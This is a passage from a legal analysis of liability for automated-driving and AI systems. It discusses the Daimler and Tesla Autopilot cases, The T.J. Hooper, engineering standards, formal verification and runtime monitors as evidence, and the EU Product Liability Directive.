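The truck in *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck* had no automated driving. In June 2020, Lupe Ortiz and her passenger had stopped or almost stopped at a red light on a California highway when a Freightliner Cascadia hit their car from behind at over 55 mph and killed them both. Daimler had offered a system called Detroit Assurance 4.0 as an option on that model since January 2017, but the dealership that ordered this truck had left it out. The system warns of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver fails to respond, a role roughly like that of Auto GCAS in a fighter jet.

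Three of Ortiz's children sued Daimler for negligent design and strict product liability. The trial judge granted Daimler summary judgment, so the company won without a trial. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 24 June 2025 in *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC*, available on FindLaw.

The children had good evidence that the safeguard was feasible and that Daimler knew its purpose. Daimler had sold collision-avoidance systems since 2009 and described this one as "life-saving technology". Years earlier, the NTSB had urged Daimler to fit collision warnings to every new vehicle. In March 2018, five months before it built this truck, Daimler announced that the system would become standard on new Cascadias, although customers could still decline it. The list price was $4,324, but one witness said the actual price was a little over $2,000.

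Daimler argued that truck makers should owe no duty of care when deciding whether to install this kind of device. California courts make exceptions to the general duty of care only where public policy clearly supports them, and they decide this for a whole category of conduct rather than for one defendant. The court found that Daimler's proposed exception would protect a manufacturer even if the device it left out was cheap, practical and known to save lives. Rear-end collisions are also plainly foreseeable, since Daimler had developed the system to prevent them.

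Daimler warned that a duty would force manufacturers to install every new invention and would discourage innovation. The court replied that the duty requires only due care in choosing whether to install a system. A jury could still find that leaving it out was reasonable, for example because the technology was new and had shortcomings. The court also did not accept that the federal regulator approved of keeping the systems optional merely because it had not made them compulsory for heavy trucks. In 2023 the regulator had proposed requiring them.

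The court did not decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability because the customer turned down the safety option, and American courts disagree about this. A federal appeals court applying Virginia law sided with the manufacturer, while courts in Minnesota and Alabama refused to let companies avoid liability for a dangerous basic version by offering safety features as extras. The California judges did reject the related argument that Daimler's contract with the dealer obliged it to deliver the truck without the system. A contract with a buyer cannot determine the manufacturer's duty to people in other cars, who had no say in it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that sells runtime monitoring as a paid extra.

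Daimler petitioned the California Supreme Court to review the decision. In September 2025 four industry groups supported the petition in a letter, *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks North America LLC* (National Association of Manufacturers, 2025). ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank, also urged the court to take the case, arguing that no product can be perfectly safe and that pursuing perfect safety often reduces safety elsewhere. That is a good reason for a jury to look carefully at false alarms and costs before it finds a breach, but it doesn't justify exempting a whole class of safety devices, including the ones that work well.

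### Autopilot on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on this road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign, through a T-junction and into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

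The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes. These facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In that order, Judge Beth Bloom decided on 26 June 2025 that a jury should hear the main claims.

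The first alleged defect was that Tesla did not limit where Autopilot worked. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was meant "only" for highways and limited-access roads, but Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road with no central divider, where people often walk and cars stop at the roadside. Tesla left it to customers to follow the manual. General Motors' Super Cruise system, by contrast, did not work outside the roads it was designed for.

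The second was that Tesla did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. Drivers who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had records of all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts, which would have been a small change to the software.

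Tesla replied that its design followed industry practice in 2019, including engineering guidance that left drivers to decide where to use such features. It also argued that its emergency braking was designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that nobody had shown that any other car would have stopped. This braking argument was reasonable. The plaintiffs' expert, Missy Cummings, could not tell whether the brakes had failed by themselves or Autopilot had suppressed them, because outsiders could not see how the systems depended on each other. But the argument did not answer the other complaints, because Super Cruise showed that a car could block such features on the wrong kind of road.

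The evidence that Tesla knew of the risk begins with a fatal 2016 crash involving another Tesla on Autopilot. After that crash, NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. Much later, the regulator NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Because that finding came after the 2019 crash, it helps to show a defect but is weak evidence of what Tesla knew at the time.

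### When the driver was also at fault

Daimler and Tesla both argued that the driver was the only legal cause of the crash, but both courts refused to stop the case before trial on that ground. The argument is attractive because an attentive driver would have avoided each collision without help.

An injury can have more than one legal cause. The court in *Ortiz* explained that whether a defendant's conduct is closely enough linked to the injury for liability depends mainly on foreseeability. Another person's carelessness does not free the manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer could foresee it. The court cited an earlier case about a worker who carelessly left the chain across a lift's entrance unfastened and fell. A self-closing gate would have prevented the fall, so a jury had to decide. This reasoning is especially strong for a device meant to protect people from careless drivers,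 because the manufacturer's duty to consider fitting it would mean nothing if a driver's carelessness always broke the chain of causation.

A manufacturer is not always liable for leaving out a safeguard. In a 2018 case, people whose car was hit by a driver using FaceTime sued Apple because the iPhone did not block the app at highway speed. They lost, partly because their reasoning could make the seller of any distracting object liable, including a map or a cup of coffee. The court in *Ortiz* distinguished that case because the phone and the car were separate products, whereas the missing braking safeguard would have been part of the truck.

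The evidence that a safeguard would have prevented the crash was much stronger in *Ortiz* than in *Benavides*. Two experts said that Detroit Assurance would have kept the truck from hitting Ortiz's car, on a straight road in clear visibility. Their reasoning did not depend on the driver's state of mind. In *Benavides*, most of the proposed alternatives for Autopilot could work only by changing what McGee did. If Autopilot had refused to operate on Card Sound Road, he would have had to steer, and he would probably have been less willing to reach for his dropped phone. But drivers without Autopilot also drop phones, and other cars had run the same stop sign. Cummings admitted that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than others, and that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

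Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries. Judge Bloom found enough evidence for a jury. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes, and the experts connected that belief to Tesla's design. The plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other way he might have been distracted. The ruling was fair at summary judgment, where a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, but the causal link was still the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case.

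In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share came to roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant at this trial. The plaintiffs had sued him separately, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had settled.

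In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals in Atlanta, where the case was still pending in July 2026. Business groups filed briefs for Tesla that month. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises the Chamber's objections, including one to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. That objection applies to any monitor that only a few companies have adopted. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, given that the jury mainly blamed the driver.

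### Negligence and design defect are different claims

The jury in *Benavides* considered only strict-liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, so the case is not a finding that Tesla was negligent. Counsel Stack's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists four claims in the lawsuit. Two reached the jury: that Autopilot's design was defective, and that Tesla failed to warn about its dangers. Judge Bloom dismissed the other two, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, the only claim with negligence in its name. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written by a defence law firm, explains that Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty of the kind a negligent misrepresentation claim needs.

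Tesla's conduct still mattered for the punitive award, because Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. But a jury can find a product defective without deciding whether its maker behaved reasonably.

Under the consumer-expectation test, one of two that Florida courts use for defective design, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect in a foreseeable use. Advertising matters a great deal under this test because it shapes what customers expect. The plaintiffs pointed to the name "Autopilot" and to the statement in a Tesla video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A developer that advertises its system as formally verified could raise expectations in the same way, especially if customers never see the assumptions behind the proof.

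Under the risk-utility test, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible and would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Super Cruise was useful evidence of such a design because it was already on sale, which made it harder to dismiss as impractical than an idea from a research paper. But manufacturers do not have to choose the safest possible design, so lacking a competitor's extra feature does not automatically make a product defective.

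The type of claim also affects who has to prove what. In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the company was careless. California's version of the design test, which Ortiz's children relied on, does not involve duty and is more demanding for companies. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury may judge the design with hindsight.

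In Tempe, the natural claim against Uber was negligence in running its tests, because Uber was testing an experimental car on public roads and had not sold it. Under Widen and Koopman's computer-driver proposal, the victim's family could instead have based its claim on how the car drove.

### What a monitor has to be worth

Suppose a monitor costs $400 per vehicle. Over the vehicle's life, it reduces the chance of a crash that causes $10 million of loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The Hand formula compares the cost with the reduction in expected loss:

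(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $10,000,000 = $500.

The monitor costs less than the harm it prevents, so leaving it out is negligent under the formula. If false alarms add $200 per vehicle, the burden rises to $600 and leaving the monitor out is no longer negligent. That $200 might include needless stops, extra wear and the occasional rear-end collision.

The result depends heavily on the original crash risk. A monitor that prevents half of the crashes is worth $400 if the risk without it is at least 1 in 12,500, and $600 if the risk is at least 1 in 8,333. Between those two risks, the result depends on the cost of false alarms. Few developers could estimate the risk of a rare crash that precisely before putting a vehicle on the road.

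The monitor's effectiveness matters just as much. With the original risk of 1 in 10,000, it must prevent 40% of the crashes to justify a cost of $400, and 60% to justify $600. A monitor that misses half of all dangerous situations would therefore justify $400 but not $600, if every alarm prevents a crash. If drivers ignore some alarms, as McGee often did, the monitor must miss fewer dangerous situations to justify the same cost.

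A formal proof doesn't supply these probabilities. An engineer might prove that a monitor always brakes in time if its sensor detects the obstacle at least 50 metres away and the road is dry. The proof doesn't show how often the vehicle would crash without the monitor, or how many of those crashes would meet both conditions. If 60% of them did, the proof would support claiming that the monitor prevents at least 60% of the crashes, a reduction worth $600. The 60% figure has to come from crash records, road tests or trials of the sensor.

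Companies also need to measure how much of a problem false alarms are. Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms, but after the crash it removed the delay and reported no increase in them. Its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not apply at 45 mph. Still, if Uber had run such a test before the crash, it would have been much better able to defend the delay, or would have found that the delay was unnecessary.

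By the same calculation, at $2,000 per truck and $10 million per death, Detroit Assurance would pay for itself if it prevented roughly one death for every 5,000 trucks over their working lives. At the list price, it would have to prevent one for about every 2,300. Experts for both sides could use real crash data to argue over those figures. If the data couldn't settle the point, Ortiz's children would lose on negligence, because they have to prove carelessness. They could still win under California's risk-benefit test, because it requires Daimler to prove that leaving the system out was justified.

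## What courts do with engineering standards and verification records

Tesla's argument that Autopilot followed industry practice in 2019 is an old kind of defence. The best-known American ruling on it is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about radios on tugboats.

### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three coal barges. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge of each tow sank. The government had been broadcasting weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs with similar tows had left the same afternoon and took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater before the storm. Three of their captains testified that they had heard the forecasts. The *Hooper*'s radio was practically useless, and the *Montrose*'s home-made set did not work properly. The captains of both tugs admitted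 that they would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts, although one later qualified his answer.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held that a tug owner had a duty to supply working radio receivers, although no statute required them, largely because almost everybody used them. One captain estimated that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios.

On appeal, Hand (1932) found no general custom among owners of equipping tugs with radio sets. Only one company did so, and the others relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. He held the tugs liable anyway, reasoning that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts ultimately decide what care is required.

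Hand wrote that some tugs had radios and some did not, and that in such a case a court could at least call the first group right and the others "too slack". Lawyers often cite the case as if hardly any tugs had radios, which is not what the trial evidence showed. Hand's remark about a lagging industry also covers a device that nobody has adopted, but he didn't need to decide that question to resolve the case.

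He also reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and the only way for a tug at sea to learn of some dangers. The two tugs had radios, but the owner neither supplied nor supervised them. A company that installs a runtime monitor and lets it stop working is therefore in much the same position as the tug owner.

### A method that most companies do not use

There appears to be no reported decision in which a party argued that formal verification itself was the standard of care. A claimant making that argument would have to reason from cases like *The T.J. Hooper*, and the result would depend on the system.

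Hand's reasons apply quite well to networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, because verification is now cheap and fairly reliable, and it can find failures that random testing misses. If even one competitor ran these checks, the claimant could argue that the competitor was right and the defendant too slack.

The argument is much weaker for a large neural network that processes camera images. No tool can prove that such a network recognises every pedestrian, so a court could hardly blame a developer for failing to use one. Choi's allowance for research that is not yet established in practice would protect the developer. The claimant would do better to argue that the developer should have added a runtime monitor or verified a smaller component, such as the rule that decides when to brake.

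Causation would also be harder to prove than it was for the tugs, whose captains told the trial court what they would have done. A claimant's expert could run a verifier on the network after the accident. A counterexample close to the conditions of the crash would be good evidence that an earlier check would have found it too. The claimant would still have to show that the developer would probably have fixed the problem. If the verifier ran out of time, the claimant would have no evidence that verification would have made a difference.

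### A survey of 107 decisions

Written standards are more specific than custom, but courts treat them much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, searched the legal database Westlaw for American decisions that mention industry or technical standards together with liability, negligence or defective design. They read the results and kept 107 cases with relevant discussions of standards. The cases they describe mostly concern conventional products, such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

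Their main finding is that "compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself". In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance*, for example, the court let the jury consider ISO standards as one factor among several but would not instruct it that breaking one was automatically negligent.

How a party can use a standard in court depends largely on what the party wants it to prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, the claimant could use a standard published after the product was made because it helped to show that a more stable design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. The same distinction would apply to verification tools. If a network designed in 2023 causes an accident and a tool from 2026 finds the fault in two seconds, that may help to show that a better network was possible,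 but it does not show that the developer could have found the fault in 2023.

Compliance counts for more when a statute gives it legal effect. A Texas statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its vehicle met the relevant federal safety standards, though a claimant can rebut this by showing that a standard was inadequate. A Michigan law, which the state's highest court applied in 2003, went further and protected makers of federally approved drugs almost completely. Federal rules can also displace a state claim, as they did in *Geier v. American Honda*, where the regulator had deliberately left carmakers a choice of designs. Pennsylvania courts, by contrast, do not let a manufacturer in a strict-liability design case tell the jury that it complied with industry standards, because the issue is the product and not the manufacturer's conduct.

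The survey covers only reported decisions that its search terms picked up, and Hurwitz and Lu do not treat it as a comprehensive dataset or calculate success rates. None of the search terms they list mentions formal verification, so the survey is weak evidence about that subject.

They also disclose that ChatGPT drafted the analysis from their case summaries and outlines, and that Hurwitz then revised it. Some errors remain. One footnote merges two of the surveyed cases, and another attributes to Hand a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning" that is not in his opinion. The main finding is still convincing because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and with standard summaries of American law, but anyone relying on a particular case should read it first.

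### A partial shield and a partial sword

Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, argues that courts should give private standards a prominent role in cases about self-driving cars. The United States has no federal safety standards written for such vehicles, and jurors have little besides private standards to compare a design with. Under his proposal, following recognised standards would partly protect a manufacturer from liability, and failing to follow them would strengthen a claimant's case without deciding it.

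Courts have let both manufacturers and claimants use engineering standards as evidence. In *Alderman v. Wysong & Miles*, the manufacturer of an industrial press could show the jury that its machine met national standards. In *Donlon v. Gluck Group*, stairs that did not meet an ASTM standard gave the claimant enough evidence of a defect to avoid losing before trial. But meeting a standard helps a defendant only if the standard addresses the danger in question, and in *Lutz v. National Crane* the court excluded standards that did not. A developer could meet the same objection if, after a crash in thick fog, it offered a proof that tiny changes in pixels do not affect its network.

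Marchant expects following industry standards to protect defendants most against punitive damages, which usually require something close to conscious disregard for safety. A federal appeals court held in *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993) that following industry standards tends to show that a defendant did not act with such disregard. But in *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), Tennessee's highest court allowed punitive damages because there was evidence that the manufacturer had consciously disregarded a serious risk, even though its practice was common in the industry.

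*Kim v. Toyota* (2018) concerned a pickup truck sold without electronic stability control as standard equipment. Marchant cites the case as allowing evidence of industry custom to show that a manufacturer acted reasonably. Hurwitz and Lu read it as allowing such evidence only for limited purposes, such as showing whether another design was feasible and what it would have cost. Their reading is better because the claim was for strict liability and did not depend on whether Toyota had been careful.

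Otherwise the two articles are compatible. Hurwitz and Lu describe how courts treat standards, and Marchant wants courts and legislatures to give standards a stronger and more predictable effect. As of mid-2025, however, he knew of no maker of self-driving cars that had publicly committed to following the main safety standards. He hopes protection in court would persuade them to commit. It might, but until they do, a claimant can't easily present those standards as industry custom.

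Companies may also write weak standards and then use them as a defence. Ronen Avraham, reviewing Marchant's article in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, compares it with his own earlier proposal for medicine. Under his scheme, doctors who followed approved guidelines would be immune from malpractice claims, but the people who wrote the guidelines would be liable if the guidelines were too lax. Marchant's proposal doesn't make people who write standards liable in this way, but it gives companies less protection than Avraham's would give doctors, because a jury could still find that a standard was outdated or biased.

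### What the standards ask for

A shield is worth only as much as the standard behind it, and the main standards leave developers a great deal of choice.

UL 4600 covers self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Developers following it write a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment. The first edition appeared in April 2020. The third added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It appears to be the latest edition, and engineers still use it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines it with a newer international standard.

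According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. It does not set a test that the vehicle must pass. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Marchant also notes that the standard requires no specific engineering approach. It therefore permits formal verification but does not require it.

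Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for pedestrians at speeds up to 50 km/h. If the brakes respond in 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 5 m/s², the car needs about 22 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The company can prove that its software always brakes in time if the camera detects the pedestrian at least 30 metres away. It then needs separate evidence, such as measured miss rates, that the camera does so in the places where the car will drive. If that evidence is weak, the company could have a safety case that covers every required topic and still have been careless.

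ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC (2023) published it in August 2023, and BSI lists the British edition as current (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-2*, 2023). The standard does not cover how to decide which products need formal methods. Because it concerns only robustness, following it would not show that a network's original answers were right.

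In aviation, regulators use the term learning assurance for evidence that the data, training and testing have produced a network that does what its designers intended. Engineers need a separate concept because they cannot trace each of a network's requirements to particular lines of code, as they do for ordinary aircraft software. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which is guidance and not binding law, treats formal methods as one possible way to provide some of this evidence. The engineering association SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint learning assurance standard, ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025. ASTM F3269 instead lets engineers pair an unverified network with a trusted monitor and backup.

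UL 4600, ISO/IEC 24029-2 and EASA's paper do not require formal verification, so a developer that never used it would not have departed from them for that reason. A claimant could still cite these documents to show that formal verification is feasible. Because ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on applying formal methods to neural networks, it makes it harder for a developer to dismiss those methods as impractical, at least for a small network. It does not show that other companies use them.

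### Getting the evidence before a jury

Few jurors could judge a safety case or a mathematical proof without an expert to explain it. In American federal courts, the judge first has to decide whether the expert's method is reliable and whether the expert has applied it properly to the facts. This requirement comes from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether they accept it.

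Many of the disputes in Hurwitz and Lu's sample were about this step. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond*, the court excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them. In *Jaycox v. Terex*, the court let an expert use "equivalent" standards because none dealt with the exact point, and it let the jury decide how much weight to give them. Experts on AI will often need to use equivalent standards too.

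A good verifier should do well under this test. The annual competition for these tools provides something close to an error rate. The 2026 version of Agate had by far the most penalties that year, so an expert who had used it would face a difficult cross-examination, if the judge admitted the evidence at all. Any expert would also have to connect the proof to the accident. A theorem about a simplified 8-by-16-pixel image would be little help in a case about a full-sized camera image.

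Judges may also exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead jurors than to help them. The word "verified" could mislead jurors, who may take it to mean "safe". Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar worry about X-rays in the 1890s, when doctors feared that juries would trust the pictures too much. Courts admitted X-rays as early as 1897, and came to require experts to explain them. That approach seems right for proofs too, provided the expert explains the assumptions as well as the result.

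Expert evidence about software can succeed without formal proof, as it did in *Bookout v. Toyota* in 2013. Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry had sped out of control as she left an Oklahoma highway in 2007, and the crash injured her badly and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code, testified that a memory fault could stop the task that controlled the throttle and that the car's safeguards might not catch it. Koopman, another expert for the plaintiffs, criticised how Toyota had developed the software. Both experts compared Toyota's work with conventional good practice, such as coding rules for car software, code reviews and independent backups.

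Toyota could cite a 2011 study in which NASA engineers examined the same kind of software for the government. The engineers used several methods, including model checking, a form of formal verification, and found no electronic cause for unintended acceleration. They warned that this did not prove that no fault existed. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, and the parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but the case shows that a developer can lose a dispute about whether it followed ordinary software practice, even if no one argues that it should have proved its software correct.

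### When the records show what the developer knew

Barr could examine Toyota's code because American courts can order each side to hand over relevant material before trial, a process called discovery. Plaintiffs increasingly want other records too. *The Role of Operational Data in Tech Platform Liability Suits* (2026), by Brattle, a consultancy that works on litigation, describes them asking technology companies for internal research and safety metrics. Verification results and monitor logs are obvious next requests.

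Suppose a verifier finds that a lane-keeping system steers into oncoming traffic when the sun is at a certain angle. The engineers record the result but release the car unchanged, and a customer's car later steers into oncoming traffic under the same conditions. The claimant can use that record to prove that the developer knew about the danger, instead of having to argue that it should have known, and can ask for punitive damages on the reasoning in *Flax*.

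A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. Under the Hand formula, a developer may reasonably leave a very rare failure alone if a fix would be expensive or would cause worse failures elsewhere. But the developer will need to show that someone weighed this before the accident. The Reluplex team set a good example on ACAS Xu by publishing its reasons for attributing the counterexamples it found to property 2 rather than to the networks. A dated explanation like that would be strong evidence of care, much stronger than one written after a lawsuit began.

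Timeouts are more ambiguous, because they show that the developer tried to verify a property but the verifier ran out of time before reaching a result. Releasing the system may still have been reasonable if the developer then tested the unresolved cases more heavily or restricted where the system could operate. If the developer did neither, the claimant could use the timeout records as a list of risks that the developer chose not to investigate further.

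Monitor logs can also help prove knowledge, as Tesla's records of George McGee's strikeouts did. A developer can more easily defend ignoring a single alarm if the monitor raises a hundred false alarms for every real one, but the developer should be able to produce measurements that show this.

According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts also treat a company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive evidence, and failing to follow its usual safety practice can support a finding of negligence if the departure increased the risk. Adopting a policy does not normally create a legal duty to outsiders unless they relied on it or it made the danger worse. Advertising that a product meets a standard is riskier. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, the court allowed expert evidence that a company had promoted its product as meeting ASTM standards without testing whether it did. A developer that advertises a "formally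 verified" system without checking the proof's assumptions on real roads could face similar evidence.

Published safety work can also help both sides in a lawsuit. In a review for Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof points to a March 2023 publication in which OpenAI described several risks of its language models and its attempts to reduce them. The document would help a claimant prove that those harms were foreseeable and help OpenAI show that it had tried to prevent them. A jury would then have to decide whether OpenAI had done enough.

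Choosing not to look for problems is a poor strategy for a developer facing ordinary negligence claims, because liability also depends on what a reasonable developer would have discovered. A developer that never ran a search as quick as Bak and Tran's could hardly offer that as an excuse, and it would lack its best evidence of care. Punitive damages, however, often depend on what the company actually knew, so ignorance can help, and this gives developers a real incentive not to look. Marchant's shield would offset some of that incentive if the standards behind it required companies to look for failures and record what they did about them.

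### Ordinary people or professionals

The discussion so far assumes that a jury may decide for itself whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. For doctors and lawyers, courts instead apply a standard of customary care, under which the jury asks only whether the defendant departed from the profession's accepted practices. If respectable practitioners disagree, a defendant who followed a minority school still meets the standard.

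Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asks whether people who build AI models should get the same treatment. He proposes three conditions for treating an occupation as a profession in this sense: the work requires judgment because its science is inexact, even good work carries a serious risk of bad outcomes, and society depends on the service. In Crootof's reading, AI development met the first two conditions but, as of 2024, not the third. Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the professional standard where experts cannot agree and ordinary reasonable care where they can. He expects more agreement than in conventional software because developers of deep neural networks use fairly similar methods.

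Whether a court applies ordinary reasonable care or the professional standard would make a large difference. Crootof suggests that OpenAI could face extensive liability under ordinary reasonable care because it had identified many of the risks itself. Under the professional standard, which requires only customary care, it could credibly argue that it met its duty by doing more than most similar companies.

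Hurwitz and Lu found little sign that courts defer to technical experts in this way outside the established professions. They also think courts will hesitate to defer to AI engineers because no licensing body can discipline them. Choi does not regard licensing as essential, because courts deferred to doctors long before medicine had its modern licences and codes of ethics. Choi's historical point is a good one, but the lack of any professional discipline is still a reason for caution, because if a court deferred to the customs of an unlicensed industry, nobody outside the industry would be checking them.

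Under the professional standard, a claimant could no longer argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt formal verification. A developer could therefore skip it without being found negligent, as long as its competitors did the same. But a court need not apply one standard to everything a developer does. Crootof notes that judges already apply ordinary care to some medical mistakes, such as a pharmacist putting the wrong drug in the bottle. Choosing a network's design may well call for professional judgment, but a jury can decide without deferring to experts whether somebody should have read an alarm or followed up a counterexample.

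## Liability without fault: the EU Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

Whether a court defers to AI engineers matters only if the injured person has to prove that the engineers were careless. Under European product liability law, the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer's level of care is irrelevant. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 version and expressly covers software, which includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud.

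The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day outside both the old rules and the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and most countries have been slow to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in about August 2026 that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished and twelve had draft laws. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. At least four countries are therefore ready, and perhaps several more, since other parliaments planned autumn votes. If a country misses the deadline,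 an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### A delivery robot at dusk

Suppose a delivery robot travels along a pavement at 2 m/s. Its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and slow it at 2 m/s², so it needs

2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.4 metres

to stop. Its planner, the software that decides when to brake, comes with a formal proof that the robot always stops in time if the perception network reports an obstacle at least 1.5 metres ahead.

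At dusk, a woman in a dark coat kneels to tie her shoelace. The network takes her for a shadow until the robot is 0.6 metres away. The robot covers 0.4 metres before the brakes respond and has 0.2 metres left in which to slow down, so it hits her at

√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8 m/s.

She falls and breaks her wrist. The theorem about the planner is still true but does not cover this accident, because the network did not report her in time.

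### Whether the robot was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what this woman expected. People are surely entitled to expect that a pavement robot will not drive into someone who is kneeling still, so she has a strong case.

In one respect, this test suits formal verification better than negligence does, because the test and the verification both concern the product rather than its makers. But the proof must cover the safety that the public expects. A proof that the whole robot, from camera to brakes, never hits a stationary person would answer her claim directly. Nobody can yet produce one for ordinary streets, for the same reason that nobody could specify a correct image for TaxiNet. The proof about the planner does not protect the robot's manufacturer,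 which is liable for the whole robot.

The proof could be much more useful to a separate company that supplied the planner. The maker of a component is liable only if that component is defective, and the proof is good evidence that the planner worked as intended. The woman could claim the full amount from either the robot's manufacturer or the supplier of the perception network, and the one that paid could then seek a contribution from the other. The planner's supplier would still have to answer the argument that a planner is itself unsafe if it relies on a single network without any check.

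A label warning that the robot may overlook people in dark clothing would not protect the manufacturer from liability. According to the directive's recitals, the numbered reasons that come before its articles, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as that caused by a user's lack of concentration, which would have made it harder for Tesla to rely on its owner's manual. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

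If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm or a runtime monitor, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A company that sold a separate monitor for the robot could therefore also face a claim if the monitor gave no alarm. A published miss rate might lower what people are entitled to expect of the monitor, but it could not excuse missing people whom any reasonable buyer would expect it to detect.

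The directive also rules out finding a product defective solely because a better one exists, so a claimant could not prove a defect just by showing that a competitor had verified more of its robot's software.

### Evidence and presumptions

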